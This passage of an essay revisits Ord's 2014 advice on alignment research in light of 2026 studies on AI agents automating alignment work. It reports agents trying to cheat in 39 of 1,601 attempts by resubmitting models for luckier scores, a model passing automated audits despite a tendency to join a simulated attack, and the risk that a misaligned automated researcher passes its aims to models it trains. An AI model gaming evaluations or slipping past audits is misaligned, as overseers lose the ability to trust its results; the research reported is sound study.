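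Africa concluded that funders should stop paying people to implement experiments and instead pay researchers with good judgement. He admitted that he had hardly any quantitative evidence about AI's ability to frame questions. The forecast for technical work was better supported because it drew on several benchmarks and on reports from AI companies.

Alignment research may also be harder to automate than the research that makes AI more capable, which would leave less time for automated alignment work before the deadline. One forum writer scored five areas of each on seven factors, including the quality of feedback and the need for new ideas, with 10 meaning easiest to speed up. The safety areas averaged 5.2 and the capability areas 6.4. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.0. The scores were personal judgements averaged with ratings from AI models, and the writer was unsure how to weight the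 factors. A commenter expected one factor to favour safety research instead, because testing a more capable AI will require tasks that take months, while much safety research can use shorter ones.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that AI systems may become better at capabilities research than at alignment research, because developers train many of them on problems whose answers a computer can verify. It adds that an automated researcher with bad aims could pass those aims on to the models it helps train, especially if few people check its work.

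### Ten faults with known tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI systems on alignment research whose results can be scored. They chose ten faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and inventing claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received its scores on three to five benchmarks, and then tried to improve them. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data or training the small model on a stronger model's answers.

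According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

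Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could test and revise their ideas, while the people submitted theirs without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by chance. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people 20 per cent. But the first figure averages the final results of several searches, and the second averages the proposals of six people. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

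The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors they used for training. One person working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. For work of this kind, the tools factor in n could be very small for a researcher who started just a few years ago.

The study also tested something close to Nesov's claim. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The results were similar, so a few hours of human guidance added nothing noticeable. Earlier research was still useful to the agents when it had become a published method or a benchmark. Both groups read the published literature first, and on sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed a technique published in 2023. In a separate test, removing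 the literature review reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. The agents also relied on benchmarks that people had already built.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of the study on Anthropic's blog by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how weak the check for side effects was. Scores on an instruction-following benchmark fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check usually missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported.

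In another test, a weaker model tried to improve a stronger one, as AI systems might have to if people relied on them to align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

Those scores came from an automated audit, and audits can miss serious problems. In September 2026, after several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it later found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions a model version that passed Anthropic's automated evaluations despite a strong tendency to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An automated researcher that raises the audit score may therefore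 leave the most dangerous behaviour in place. Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow when faults appear only after days of work, because each experiment will then take much longer than half an hour.

The study followed Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an April report on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Anthropic says its agents outperformed human researchers at that task too. That task also had a score the agents could try to raise.

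### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when the data in a table has changed too much for a model to handle reliably. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and processors for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

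They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, except with one fault in the software that ran them. They had repaired crashed machines, run hundreds of experiments and written full papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed because of poor judgement. Both began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers' first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent spent even half its budget for model use, although neither paper met the agent's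 own standard.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the scores were far below acceptance, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way in a repeat of one experiment. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

Since both studies used Opus 4.8, their results probably differ mainly because of the tasks, though the time limits and software also differed. The pattern fits the January 2025 argument well. Coding now takes much less work, but AI still has difficulty choosing good questions and recognising poor answers. Researchers who delayed engineering-heavy projects in 2025 probably saved a lot of work, and have so far gained much more than those who delayed the thinking.

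*Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026) supports the same conclusion. It studied people directing research agents to create benchmarks, and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that current agents were not good enough at locating cheating. Chen's agents needed good benchmarks before they could start, so building benchmarks is among the better uses of a human researcher's time now.

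### Ord's advice twelve years later

The decade that Ord wanted people to spend mainly on building capacity is over. His current median date of 2038 is slightly earlier than the expert dates of 2040 and 2050 that he relied on in 2014. If that date is right, the field is halfway between his essay and 2038, and by his schedule people should be shifting towards direct research about now.

The dates for automated research are earlier but no more certain. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI could speed up progress in algorithms tenfold by the end of 2031. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, which measures AI capabilities, specialists gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would triple the pace of AI research and development by 2029. Forecasters with good track records gave 8 per cent.

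Ord expected people to build better tools, but his essay doesn't consider that the tools might do the research. That possibility affects how long each kind of capacity he wanted people to build will stay useful. Money should stay useful because it can pay for agents at $4 an hour, but training people to run experiments loses its value quickly if AI systems will soon run them. As an extreme case, one forum writer said that if an AI that could safely solve alignment arrived tomorrow, there would be little point in a training programme for new researchers this summer. Training in how to frame a question or spot a bad result should stay useful for longer, but perhaps not for a whole career.

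Chen's study offers a little evidence about the direct research of that decade. The techniques it describes as dominant in the agents' work on sycophancy, power seeking and disguised harmful requests all date from 2023 or 2024, the end of the period. Ord would have predicted this, because researchers in 2014 could not have designed training methods for language models like these. But the study covers only faults that already have tests, and the newer techniques may build on older research that the agents never needed to read.

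The EA Forum's 2026 discussion of the essay included a poll on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth over the decade "at the expense of research". Besides the reader who thought the movement had neglected its growth, two others explained their answers. One wished the movement had recruited as the School for Moral Ambition does, by persuading students to choose a meaningful career over a well-paid one. The other said her answer largely reflected her view that people who expect AI soon have more influence on the debate than their arguments justify.

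Three opinions can't show whether people used the decade well. The statement was also about all of the movement's research, not only alignment, and it treated research as one activity competing with growth, although Ord wanted more course-setting research in the first decade.
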